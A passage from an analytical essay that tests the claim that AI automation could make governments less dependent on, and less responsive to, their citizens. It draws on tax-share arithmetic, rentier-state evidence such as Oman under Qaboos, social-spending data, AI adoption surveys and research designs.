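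The labor share would not have to fall as far as it first appears for government revenue to fall in real terms. The results imply that the economy grows by about 4.5 percent a year, which is roughly the US rate with inflation included. A government that collected the same number of dollars after ten years of inflation would be much poorer. If growth were 2 percent a year after inflation, revenue would fall in real terms if the labor share dropped to about 39 percent by the tenth year, which is still a very large drop.

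Long also uses a tax rate of 17 percent on labor income, which appears to leave out payroll contributions. According to the OECD's figures, income tax and social contributions together came to about 16 percent of US GDP in 2023, or roughly 29 percent of labor income, though investors paid some of the income tax.

Even if every number in it is right, Long's calculation is about total revenue, while Drago and Laine worry about how much governments depend on workers. On her assumptions, the government would have as many dollars in the tenth year as at the start, but the share from wages would have fallen from 57 to about 33 percent. The concern behind the rentier comparison is that a government can keep its revenue while depending much less on workers.

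Her historical argument is better. The labor share survived electrification, computers and the internet, and Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that demand for some human work may last. But those technologies all left many tasks that only people could do. The disagreement is over whether AI will leave such tasks too, which tax records can't show in advance.

#### Between the extremes

Bastani and colleagues take a middle position. Their November 2026 scenarios for the European Union are academic calculations, not a treasury's forecast, and assume far less automation than Korinek and Lockwood do. In them, tax receipts grow, but more slowly than output.

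Comparing countries casts doubt on labor-tax dependence as a warning sign. In Bastani and colleagues' benchmark, Slovakia's and Greece's deficits grow by over three times as much as those of Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Yet dependence is lower in Slovakia (53 percent) and Greece (44 percent) than in Luxembourg (56 percent) and the Netherlands (55 percent). The growth in deficits in the model depends mainly on the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital, which the share doesn't reveal.

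### Taxing AI itself

A government that expected its wage taxes to shrink could tax the use of AI. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process and that companies use to set prices. With a 10 percent tax, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer. Following Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only final use, so a firm that used a chatbot to deal with another firm would pay no tax on that use.

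Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI, wherever the company hosts the model. Otherwise, countries without AI companies of their own might lose wage taxes and gain nothing. Firms that rent out computing power would check the token counts to stop AI companies from underreporting. Irwin and colleagues accept that people who run models on their own machines would be hard to tax, and that the countries with the leading AI companies might block the idea.

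Limiting a token tax to final use protects investment but leaves a small base. For a 10 percent tax to raise 1 percent of GDP, households would have to spend 10 percent of GDP on AI services. In the US, where consumption is about two-thirds of income, that would be roughly one in every seven dollars people spend. Even then, the tax would replace only about a seventeenth of what income tax and social contributions raise across the OECD.

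The OECD would presumably record a token tax with taxes on goods and services, next to VAT, but Drago and Laine's warning sign and the Intelligence Curse Index both track corporate tax. A state that came to depend on token taxes could therefore pass Drago and Laine's test, because corporate tax's share of its revenue would fall as the new revenue came in.

### When a falling share is good news

Changes in tax law can shift the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work as much as automation does. The OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026) describes countries raising top income tax rates, changing how they tax capital income, and increasing social contributions. Some of these reforms raise the share and others could lower it, regardless of automation.

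The made-up country can illustrate this. In each row below, total income is 100.

| What happens | Wage tax | Capital tax | Consumption tax | Revenue | Labor-tax dependence | Tax rate on wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18 | 6 | 8 | 32 | 56% | 30% |
| Automation cuts wages from 60 to 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 8 | 30.5 | 49% | 30% |
| Parliament halves the wage tax and raises consumption taxes | 9 | 6 | 17 | 32 | 28% | 15% |
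| Voters elect a party that cuts the wage tax and taxes AI profits more | 15 | 9 | 8 | 32 | 47% | 25% |

Automation causes the smallest fall in dependence on taxes from work. The largest comes from switching to consumption taxes, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, in a country where nobody has lost a job. The government that did what its voters asked appears slightly more detached from its citizens than the one whose workers lost a sixth of their wages.

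The last column helps separate these cases. It shows what statisticians call an implicit tax rate, which is taxes on employees' pay divided by total pay in the national accounts. If dependence falls while this rate stays the same, either wages have shrunk relative to the rest of the economy or the government is collecting more from other taxes, and the labor share helps to tell which. In the made-up country, raising consumption taxes from 8 to 17 without changing the wage tax would cut dependence from 56 to 44 percent. If the rate falls too, the law has changed, or perhaps the mix of high and low earners has.

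Both things could happen together. If wages fell to 50 and voters then chose the tax changes in the last row, dependence would drop from 56 to 39 percent. At the old tax rates it would drop to 49 percent, so about 7 points of the fall come from the lost wages and 10 from the tax changes. EU countries already produce the split of income tax needed for this calculation, but it takes more than a year and a half to arrive.

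Supporters of the fiscal-dependence view could reply that the voters' reasons don't matter for long. Once a state depends on AI profits for revenue, its officials need workers less, even if the workers asked for the change. Doing what voters want in 2030 could make the government less responsive to them in 2045.

That reply is stronger if the voters can't undo their decision. In the last row of the table, wages are still 60, so a later parliament could put the wage tax back to 30 percent and recover its old revenue. If wages had fallen to 20, the same tax would bring in only 6. The tax a government could raise from work is therefore a better guide to its dependence than the tax it collects. That potential revenue depends far more on the labor share than on the tax code.

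## What spending on citizens reveals

A government that can't raise much tax from wages has less reason to spend money making its people productive. But it might spend more on them, because people without jobs need support and may be angry. Oil states have done both, and scholars disagree about which is normal.

Rentier theory predicts that rulers will spend generously on citizens, because benefits keep people out of politics. Mathematical models of how oil autocrats try to keep power and get rich instead predict that they will neglect citizens, partly because educated people are better at organizing against them.

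### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, *American Political Science Review*, 2023) starts with one country that fits each prediction. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each from that decade on.

In Oman under Sultan Qaboos, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, which Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years and was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Child mortality normally counts deaths before age five and infant mortality only those before age one, so if Eibl and Hertog's labels are right, the gap between the two countries is even wider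 than these figures suggest.

Oil money alone wasn't enough to make Oman's government spend on its citizens. Oil income began in the 1960s under Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, who spent 75 percent of the 1968 budget on defense, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He thought schools bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

Rebels rose against him anyway, in a regional revolt that began in 1965 and turned into a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country. By 1970 a second group was attacking towns in the north. In July that year Qaboos deposed his father with British help. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by December, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept expanding the army, which he could afford because oil revenue was growing fast. By 1976 he had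 defeated the rebels.

### Welfare as a response to fear

Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers provide broad welfare when an organized mass movement threatens to replace them. Without such a threat, they expect rulers to keep the money for themselves and a small circle. Short-lived protests don't frighten a ruler for long enough to produce broad welfare, and better clinics don't win over separatists, who want their own state. Rulers without oil may be just as frightened, but they have to choose between spending on the military and spending on welfare.

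To test this beyond Oman, they used a database in which experts rate from 0 to 4 how strongly movements against the political system threaten each government. They counted a rating of 3 or higher as a serious threat, and a country as oil-rich if it had consistently earned at least $500 of oil income per person. They used a version of synthetic control, the method Masi and Ricciuti applied to oil discoveries, to estimate how each threatened country would have developed without the threat.

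The outcomes were school enrollment and two scores, from 0 to 4, for how equally people could get basic education and health care. Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* reports average effects over the 15 years after a threat appeared. An asterisk marks estimates that were not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Outcome | Oil-rich, rebels want the central government | Oil-rich, rebels want to secede | Oil-poor, rebels want the central government |
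|---|---|---|---|
| Health equality (0–4) | +0.25 | +0.06* | −0.01* |
| Education equality (0–4) | +0.22 | +0.36 | −0.09* |
| Primary enrollment (points) | +9.7 | −8.9 | −5.9 |
| Secondary enrollment (points) | +15.0 | +0.4* | −0.5* |

Only the first column shows improvement in every row, as the theory predicts. The 15-point rise in secondary enrollment is large, but it is based on nine threatened countries. Separatist revolts in oil states seem to have improved education equality even more, which the theory doesn't predict, but that figure is based on only five countries.

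The result held for left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution, but not for religious and far-right movements, which formed a small, mixed group. It disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with income from minerals or foreign aid, although these sums were much smaller. Repression increased after all kinds of revolt, so oil-rich rulers seem to have combined welfare with force. Because historical budget records are incomplete, the main tests measure health and schooling rather than spending.

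Welfare in Oman reflected a kind of popular power, since Qaboos feared a revolution, but it didn't give citizens a say in government. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers prefer welfare to elections and parliaments because it leaves them in control of policy.

The Intelligence Curse questions whether such generosity would last, since a government that had bought off its people could later go back to repressing them. Oman is evidence against this. The left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government kept paying for good public services. Eibl and Hertog explain that welfare programs are hard to reverse because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. The sultan may also have continued to fear unrest. When protests reached Oman in 2011, he ordered the creation of 50,000 jobs and a monthly payment for job seekers.

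If benefits can outlast the threat that produced them by decades, they are a poor early warning of disempowerment, because citizens could lose their power over a government long before it cut their benefits.

### Whether resource money crowds out schools and clinics

Several studies have found that countries dependent on natural resources spend less on their citizens. *Natural resources* (Cockx and Francken, 2016) used data on 140 countries from 1995 to 2009 and found that such countries spent a smaller share of GDP on public education. The effect came mainly from resources concentrated in a few places, such as oil and minerals. A working-paper version, *Is there a Natural Resource Curse on Education Spending?*, found that resource dependence reduced this spending indirectly by weakening governments' accountability and by crowding out industries that employ skilled workers.

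Cockx and Francken's *Extending the concept of the resource curse* (2014) found the same pattern for public health spending, even after accounting for weak accountability and unstable revenue. Their *Natural resource wealth and public social spending in the Middle East* (2015) found that oil had a particularly strong effect on social spending in the Middle East and North Africa.

But measuring spending against GDP can exaggerate the effect. Suppose a country with a GDP of 80 spends 4 on schools, or 5 percent, and then finds oil worth 20 a year. If school spending stays at 4, its share of GDP falls to 4 percent, even though schools get as much money as before.

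Eibl and Hertog also object that most studies compare oil states with equally rich countries that have no oil, and those countries often got rich partly by educating their people. A fairer comparison would be with the same country if it had never found oil. They cite a few studies that control only for conditions before the oil arrived, which found that resources improved health and education.

Endrikat (2017), in *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, avoided part of the problem by measuring education as a share of the government's budget. He compared 139 countries between 1992 and 2010, though missing data reduced the number in each test. The average government spent 13 percent of its budget on education. In his comparison with a full set of controls, an extra 10 percent of GDP in resource income went with an education share about 4.4 points lower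 in a very autocratic country, and no lower in a solid democracy. (These figures use a seven-point scale and countries three points more autocratic and two points less autocratic than average.)

Resource-rich autocracies also seemed to spend more on social protection, such as pensions and benefits, but that result faded once Endrikat added controls. He expected them to spend more on their armies too, but found no sign of it. The education result held up in a test designed to rule out reverse causation, though the test covered only about 40 former colonies. The result mostly faded when he compared countries with their own past. As with oil and democracy, the evidence is strongest in comparisons between countries, where hidden differences can mislead.

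There is little newer evidence. A master's thesis by Zhalturova on 47 developing countries from 2009 to 2021 found that higher oil revenue was associated with higher public spending. This doesn't contradict Endrikat, because oil money could increase spending on schools while reducing their share of total public spending.

### What the total is made of

According to the OECD's *Social spending* page, updated in April 2025, public social spending in member countries averaged 20 percent of GDP in 2019, 23 percent in 2020 and an estimated 20.5 percent in 2022. In 17 countries with long records, it rose from 7.9 percent in 1960 to 17.9 percent in 2000. In 2024 it was just over 30 percent in Austria, Finland and France, and 15 percent or less in six countries, including Chile, Mexico and Ireland.

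Ireland is on that list partly because multinational companies' profits inflate its GDP. AI profits could inflate GDP elsewhere in the same way. If social spending stayed at 20 while AI raised GDP from 100 to 125, it would fall from 20 to 16 percent of GDP without anyone's benefits being cut.

The total also combines items with little in common. It excludes education and most public salaries, so the table adds both.

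| Part | Rough size across the OECD | Recent trend | What moves it besides AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investment* | | | |
| Schools and universities | About 5% of GDP | Flat or falling since the mid-2000s, but more per student | Number of children |
| Training and job-search help | Well under 1% of GDP | Jumps in recessions | Unemployment |
| *Insurance and transfers* | | | |
| Pensions | 7.7% of GDP | Rising in the long run | Aging, retirement rules |
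| Family benefits | About 2% of GDP | Depends on policy | Births, child care policy |
| Unemployment benefits | About a quarter of sickness and disability benefits | Jumped in the pandemic | Layoffs |
| *Both* | | | |
| Health care | 5.8% of GDP | Rising, with a pandemic peak | Aging, medical costs |
| *Public jobs* | A little under a fifth of all workers | Fairly steady | Size of public services |

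The pension and health figures are OECD estimates from around the time of the pandemic, reported in Healthcare Business International's *Covid led to massive boost in social spending*. Spending on child health counts as investment, but the headline figures don't separate it from care for older people.

Pensions alone make up nearly two-fifths of social spending, so aging can move the total a lot. To remove its effect, researchers can split pension spending into two parts:

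$$\frac{\text{pensions}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{\text{older people}}{\text{working-age people}} \times \frac{\text{pension per older person}}{\text{GDP per working-age person}}$$

If a country has 40 older people for every 100 of working age, and the average pension is 20 percent of GDP per working-age person, pensions cost 8 percent of GDP. If the number of older people rises to 50, the cost rises to 10 percent without any change in the law. If spending instead stays at 8 percent, the average pension falls by a fifth, to 16 percent of GDP per working-age person.

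Public wages can be transfers in practice. In Kuwait and Qatar, most employed citizens have state jobs, and some of these jobs are closer to a benefit than to work. If an AI system took over an office's work and the government kept the staff, their salaries would become transfers, but the accounts would still list them as wages.

### Three routes to the same total

Suppose AI takes the jobs of 10 people in a country with a labor force of 100. Output stays at 100, and the government has been spending 20 on social benefits. Spending could rise in any of these ways:

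- **Automatically.** An old law entitles anybody who loses a job to 0.4 a year. Ten people claim it, and nobody in government decides anything.
- **Because voters demand it.** There is no such law, but the displaced workers and their neighbors elect a party that promises one. Parliament then gives each of the ten people 0.4.
- **Because rulers buy calm.** Crowds gather in the capital. The government announces a payment of 0.2 for each of the 20 people it thinks likeliest to riot, and most of the displaced workers get nothing.

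Social spending is 24 in all three cases. In the first, citizens benefit from influence that an earlier generation used. In the second, they have used their own influence. In the third, their only power is to frighten the government, and the government could remove that power with better surveillance.

Real countries would mix these. The 2020 rise in spending, 3 points of GDP, came largely from health care, unemployment benefits and labor-market programs. Some of the increase was automatic, and governments approved some of it in a hurry. More than four-fifths of the rise in the ratio came from extra spending, and the rest from a fall in GDP. Almost all of the rise was gone by 2022, so a large swing in either direction is weak evidence about citizens' long-run influence.

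Keeping citizens calm with payments may also take a lot of money. Cordella and Onder argue in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (2020) that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. They find that direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively. If that holds for AI income, a government that fears unrest might pay citizens about as much as a democratic one, and even the size of the payments wouldn't distinguish the two.

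### Sharper signs

#### Investment against transfers

On the fiscal-dependence view, governments would cut spending that makes people productive before spending that keeps them quiet. But the ratio of education to social spending can fall without any such cut. In all three cases above, a country that kept spending 5 on education would see the ratio fall from 25 percent to about 21, because social spending rose. Spending per pupil is a better sign to watch, since it doesn't react to unemployment or to the number of children.

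Rising investment in education is weak evidence that citizens have influence. In Oman, Qaboos spent money on schools to keep the country calm, and Eibl and Hertog cite research by Agustina Paglayan on governments that used schools to teach obedience. A fall in spending per pupil while transfers grow would be more informative, particularly if spending on adult training also fell.

#### Rights against favors

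Another sign is whether people can claim a benefit in court or receive it only for as long as a minister allows. This bears on Kulveit and colleagues' worry that payments give the state leverage over citizens. Researchers could measure what share of social spending goes to people with a legal claim to it, how often courts overrule officials who refuse a claim, and how many votes it would take to end a program.

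A right written into law distinguishes the voters' law from the payments to likely rioters, but not from the old unemployment law. This sign is also easy to fake, because a legal right gives citizens little protection where judges obey the ruler.

Even in a democracy, a payment that looks like a legal right can depend on the government's discretion. A formula in law sets the size of Alaska's oil dividend, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it. The next year the state's supreme court upheld the veto, because the legislature has to approve the money every year like any other spending. A researcher who had read only the formula would have wrongly classified the dividend as a right.

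#### Whether spending follows opinion

Wlezien and Soroka's thermostat model gives the most direct test, because it estimates whether budgets rise after people ask for more. Researchers would first have to remove the automatic part of any increase, by calculating what the new number of claimants would have received under the old rules and subtracting that from actual spending. In the first case this leaves nothing, and in the second it leaves the whole increase of 4.

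A test of government responsiveness wouldn't reliably identify a ruler who spends money on citizens to keep them calm. The Omani rebels' main complaint was that the country stayed poor while its oil income grew, and Qaboos responded to it quickly. If pollsters had been working in Oman in 1970, the test might have rated him a very responsive ruler.

Researchers can poll citizens in such states. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes experiments in which Qataris chose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending. Their choices produced a clear ranking of what they wanted, which a researcher could compare with Qatar's budget. But a close match could mean either that citizens have influence or that the government is good at working out the cheapest way to keep them content.

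Comparing who gets the money would help show whether a government is responding to voters or to fear of unrest. If it is responding to voters, people who are unlikely to riot, such as laid-off accountants in their fifties, receive as much as anyone else. If spending follows the wishes of groups that can make trouble and ignores equally strong wishes from other groups, fear is the likelier explanation. The same comparison in years without unrest would be better, but it might take a decade to collect enough of those years.

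### When cutting schools would make sense

The resource evidence is strongest for education spending, and the prediction of the fiscal-dependence view is clearest there. A well-meaning government could also justify cutting education more easily than other spending, because AI might make schooling less useful for earning a living.

Suppose a year of school costs the state 12 and raises a pupil's later pay by 2 a year for 40 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the extra pay is worth about 46 today. If the state taxes it at 40 percent, it gets back about 18, so even a government that cares only about revenue will pay for the year of school.

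If AI halves the pay gain to 1 a year, the extra pay is worth 23, which is still far more than the school costs, but the state gets back only about 9. A government that cares about its citizens would keep the school open, while one that cares only about revenue would close it. Cutting schools that are worth their cost to citizens but not to the state's budget would therefore be good evidence of neglect.

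If the gain drops to 0.4 a year, the extra pay is worth about 9 in total, less than the cost. Closing the school might then be reasonable, unless people value it for something other than pay. Many do, because schools look after children while parents work and teach people to read a law or a budget. A government that wanted fewer critics would have its own reason to cut that teaching, as Sultan Said did.

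Nobody can observe the pay gain from education in advance, because it depends on wages decades from now. Current wages of graduates and non-graduates give a rough idea, though they come from people who left school before AI spread. Governments could also spend less because there are fewer pupils or because AI tutors make good teaching cheaper, and neither would harm pupils. Test scores and spending per pupil would help to rule out these explanations.

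Spending on child health is a useful comparison for spending on schools, because parents want a sick child treated whatever the child will one day earn. Lower returns on schooling would therefore not justify cutting vaccinations or children's hospitals. If spending per child fell for both schools and clinics while people still wanted more of both, the innocent explanations would be hard to believe. If only school spending fell, and voters had asked for the money to go to adult training or longer holidays, the change would look like a country adjusting to a world with less work.

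## Whether a change could be traced to AI

Suppose that in the early 2030s spending per child falls for both schools and clinics, or popular proposals lose most of their advantage over unpopular ones. To attribute the change to AI, someone would have to show that AI had replaced enough work by then to matter, and that older causes couldn't have produced the same change. So far AI has had only a small effect on work, while the older causes are large.

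### How much work AI has replaced

Surveys put the share of firms that use AI anywhere from 18 to 86 percent. The largest survey, by the US Census Bureau, samples about 1.2 million businesses and asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent said yes between December 2025 and May 2026. Larger firms use AI more, so the firms that said yes employ about 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share of firms using AI at 39.7 percent in information, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail.

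These numbers aren't comparable with those from before November 2025, when the Census Bureau switched from asking about AI "in producing goods or services" to asking about AI in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) put adoption at about 18 percent at the end of 2025. Its figures imply about 9.6 percent on the old question, after a year in which adoption grew by 3.9 points. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that, weighted by employment, use had slipped by a point to 11 percent in late 2025. Joining the old and new series would therefore show a sharp rise in November 2025, when adoption seemed to have stalled.

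The figure of 86 percent comes from alumni of a Goldman Sachs program for small businesses, who are hardly typical. An intermediate figure comes from a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, 69 percent of their firms used some kind of AI.

Few of these firms have replaced workers with AI. More than 90 percent of the executives saw no effect on employment between 2023 and 2025. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni who use AI, 84 percent reported no change in their workforce, 6 percent had cut jobs and 5 percent had added them, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The executives expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the three years to 2028. If wages fell by 0.7 percent in the made-up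 country used earlier to illustrate tax shares, its labor-tax dependence would fall from 56.3 to 56.1 percent. Dutch company owners changed their country's figure about ten times as much in one year by paying themselves profits early.

The best evidence that AI has displaced anyone concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firing them. Experienced workers in the same occupations show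 no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google economists had blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. But they acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They describe their findings as descriptive rather than causal.

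Even if AI caused the whole gap, tax revenue would barely change. If young people in exposed jobs would normally earn 2 percent of all wages, a 19 percent shortfall would cut total wages by about 0.4 percent, or by less if some of them earned money in other jobs.

### A labor share that was already falling

The labor share has moved much more. In the third quarter of 2026, US workers outside farming received 53.0 percent of business output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) instead measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

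The official series is down 1.6 percent on a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). That is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with the long-run average of 0.1 points a year that Long calculated from a somewhat different measure. The quarterly figures are also revised after publication. The first estimate for the second quarter was 52.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). If 53.0 percent was a record low three months later, statisticians must have raised the second-quarter figure by then.

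Most of the fall in the US labor share happened before AI could do much paid work, though taken alone the fall looks like the second link in the causal chain from automation to unresponsive government. The share averaged 61.7 percent in the 1990s and has averaged 55.5 percent since the start of 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, found that by 2022 the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression.

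Economists have plenty of explanations for the earlier decline:

- **Tax law.** Owners of small companies cut their tax bills by taking their earnings as profit. A doctor who owns her practice might earn 300, pay herself a salary of 150 and call the rest profit, although she does the same work as before. econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that such relabeling explains about a third of the decline.
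- **Older machines, weaker unions and trade.** Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) lists all three, and notes that corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent of income over the same decades.
- **Market power.** Karabarbounis also examines rising markups and the growing concentration of business in a few large firms.

The post-pandemic drop in the labor share doesn't look new either. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that the share moved with the business cycle much as it had in earlier periods, and that shifts of activity between parts of the economy contributed about as much as before. An economist told Fortune (2026) in January that automation was to blame, but that term covers forty years of factory robots and office software as well as chatbots.

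Industry data could help separate AI's effect on the labor share from that of older causes. NBER's *Trends in Factor Shares* reports that the earlier decline reached most industries around the world, including retail, and most US states. If AI has replaced the older causes, the labor share should now be falling much faster in information and finance, where a third or more of firms use AI, than in retail, where about one in seven do. If it is falling equally fast in all three, that would point to the older causes.

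### Aging, interest and mobile profits

Public finances also change slowly for reasons other than AI, and aging is probably the largest. The average OECD country had about 22 people over 65 for every 100 of working age in 2000 and about 33 in 2025, and the OECD projects about 52 in 2050. With pensions at 7.7 percent of GDP and benefits keeping pace with incomes, the projected aging would raise their cost to about 12 percent by 2050, or roughly 1.8 points of GDP a decade. In the EU benchmark that Bastani and colleagues modeled, automation widened the deficit by about one point in total.

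Interest on government debt takes money that voters might have wanted for something else. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the US federal government's net interest payments rose from about 1.5 percent of GDP in 2021 to about 3.2 percent in 2025, when they took up nearly a fifth of its revenue. A government in that position may turn down popular spending in every area, and on a chart this would look as if officials had stopped responding to voters.

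Tax competition between countries can hide AI's effect on how much governments depend on labor taxes. Average corporate tax rates in OECD countries fell from about 32 percent in 2000 to about 24 percent, partly because countries were competing for multinational firms. If AI profits grew while countries kept cutting the tax rate on them, governments would still get most of their revenue from taxing wages, even after a good deal of automation.

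### Party control as a rival cause and a model

Party control is the strongest rival explanation for a decline in how well American states represent their citizens. In *Laboratories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grumbach (2022) used a statistical model to combine 51 indicators of electoral democracy into a yearly score for each state from 2000 to 2018. The indicators included waiting times at polling places, voter registration rules and how far district maps favor one party.

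He then compared changes in the score using difference-in-differences. Suppose a state's score falls from 1.0 to 0.7 after a party takes control, while scores in states without such a change rise from 0.8 to 0.95. The state's score fell by 0.3 while the others rose by 0.15, so the estimated effect is −0.45. Like fixed effects, the method removes lasting differences between states, but it assumes that the state's score would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others.

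Grumbach found that Republican control of a state's government lowered its score by 0.44 to 0.48 standard deviations. Much of the drop came from new district maps and election laws after the party's gains in 2010. Competition between the parties raised scores modestly. Polarization had almost no effect, and changes in a state's racial makeup had little.

His index includes a measure of how far each state's policies differ from its residents' views, so it partly overlaps with what a test of disempowerment would measure. If party control of AI-heavy states happened to change in the same years, their scores could fall by almost half a standard deviation without any effect from AI. A crude comparison could also make AI appear good for democracy even if it had no effect, because West Coast and northeastern states score highest on the index and are home to much of the technology industry.

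Grumbach's way of checking his result is worth copying. He repeated the analysis with equal weights for all the indicators, with 100,000 sets of random weights, with newer estimators that handle states changing party control in different years, and with a form of synthetic control. The result held each time, whereas estimates of the median American's influence depend heavily on the method.

Researchers can't simply substitute AI for party control, though. Party control changes on a known day, and in many states it doesn't change at all, whereas AI spreads gradually to every state.

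Weaker democracy may also change a state's economy. *The economic consequences of democratic backsliding* (Boese-Schlosser, Desbordes and colleagues, 2025) uses data through 2023 and identifies sustained declines in democracy in 18 to 33 states, depending on how large a decline is required. Inequality and poverty rose in these states, while business research and patenting fell. If weaker democracy contributed to these changes, a link between low wages and unresponsive government doesn't show that the low wages came first.

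They used a method that could be useful for studying AI because it doesn't assume that all states would otherwise have followed the same trend. It extracts common patterns from the states that never backslid, then allows each of the other states to respond to those patterns differently. For example, a national technology boom might raise incomes twice as much in one state as in another. Ordinary difference-in-differences could mistake that gap for an effect of politics, and a study of AI would often have the same problem.

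### Different mechanisms, the same reading

AI could also affect policy without changing where the government gets its revenue. The biggest AI companies already have the money and motive to influence governments, while wages still fund nearly everything the state does.

Regulation of AI itself is the obvious place to look for a change that could be traced to AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In Pew Research Center results published the same year, 58 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far.

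Federal action since then has been mixed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. By autumn 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a general AI safety law.

States have done more. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

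In the same period, AI investors and executives also put money into politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers in August 2025 of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes what it sees as heavy state regulation. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. It shares some funders and staff with the fund that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports safeguards.

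In Gilens and Page's data, most policy changes with 80 percent support didn't happen within four years. A popular proposal's failure to become federal law within two years is therefore usual, and doesn't by itself show that companies paid the government to ignore its citizens. Two other things could also explain it: voters can want rules without caring enough to base their vote on them, and many officials worry about falling behind China.

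The scoring also depends on which proposals a researcher lists. "Pass federal safety rules" counts as a failure of representation so far, while "Stop the states from regulating" counts as a success because Congress refused to do something that most people opposed. The executive order moves policy back toward the unpopular side. This one issue gives evidence both for and against responsiveness within six months, so no single issue is enough to support the argument.

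The pattern across many issues and places could distinguish the effects of lobbying from those of the loss of fiscal dependence. The table lists the evidence each mechanism should produce.

| What has happened | Labor-tax dependence | Where policy departs from opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The state needs its workers less | Falls first | On most issues, and most in places where AI replaced wages |
| AI companies spend on politics | Need not change | On issues that affect AI companies |
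| Officials hand decisions to software | Need not change | In the agencies that adopted it |
| Displaced workers elect a party that changes the voting rules | Falls | In places that changed hands |
| Parliament is gridlocked | Need not change | On all issues, since fewer proposals of any kind pass |

People will argue mainly over the first two rows. If public opinion kept its old influence on farm subsidies, prisons and road building while AI companies got their way on data centers and liability law, the problem would be lobbying. It might well be serious, and Kulveit and colleagues would count it as a way economic power turns into political power. But it wouldn't support the claim that governments listen because they need people's taxes, and protecting the tax base would do nothing about it.

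### Comparing places and setting predictions in advance

The most promising design compares places by how exposed their jobs were to automation before it happened. Researchers rate how much of each job AI could do, then average the ratings for each area, weighted by each job's share of local pay in, say, 2019. Suppose 30 percent of the pay in one town comes from office jobs that rate 0.8, and the rest comes from jobs that rate 0.2. The town's exposure is 0.38. A town that gets only 10 percent of its pay from the office jobs has an exposure of 0.26. Politics in 2030 can't have caused either number, which removes the worry that unresponsive governments attract or repel AI.

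The Census survey can show whether exposed places adopt more AI, because it reports results for states and for the 25 largest metropolitan areas, according to the National Academies. Small differences will be hard to detect. The EIG, a Washington research group, found that estimates for individual industries were off by about 1 to 3 percentage points either way, and the national figure changed by about 3 points between the start of 2026 and May.

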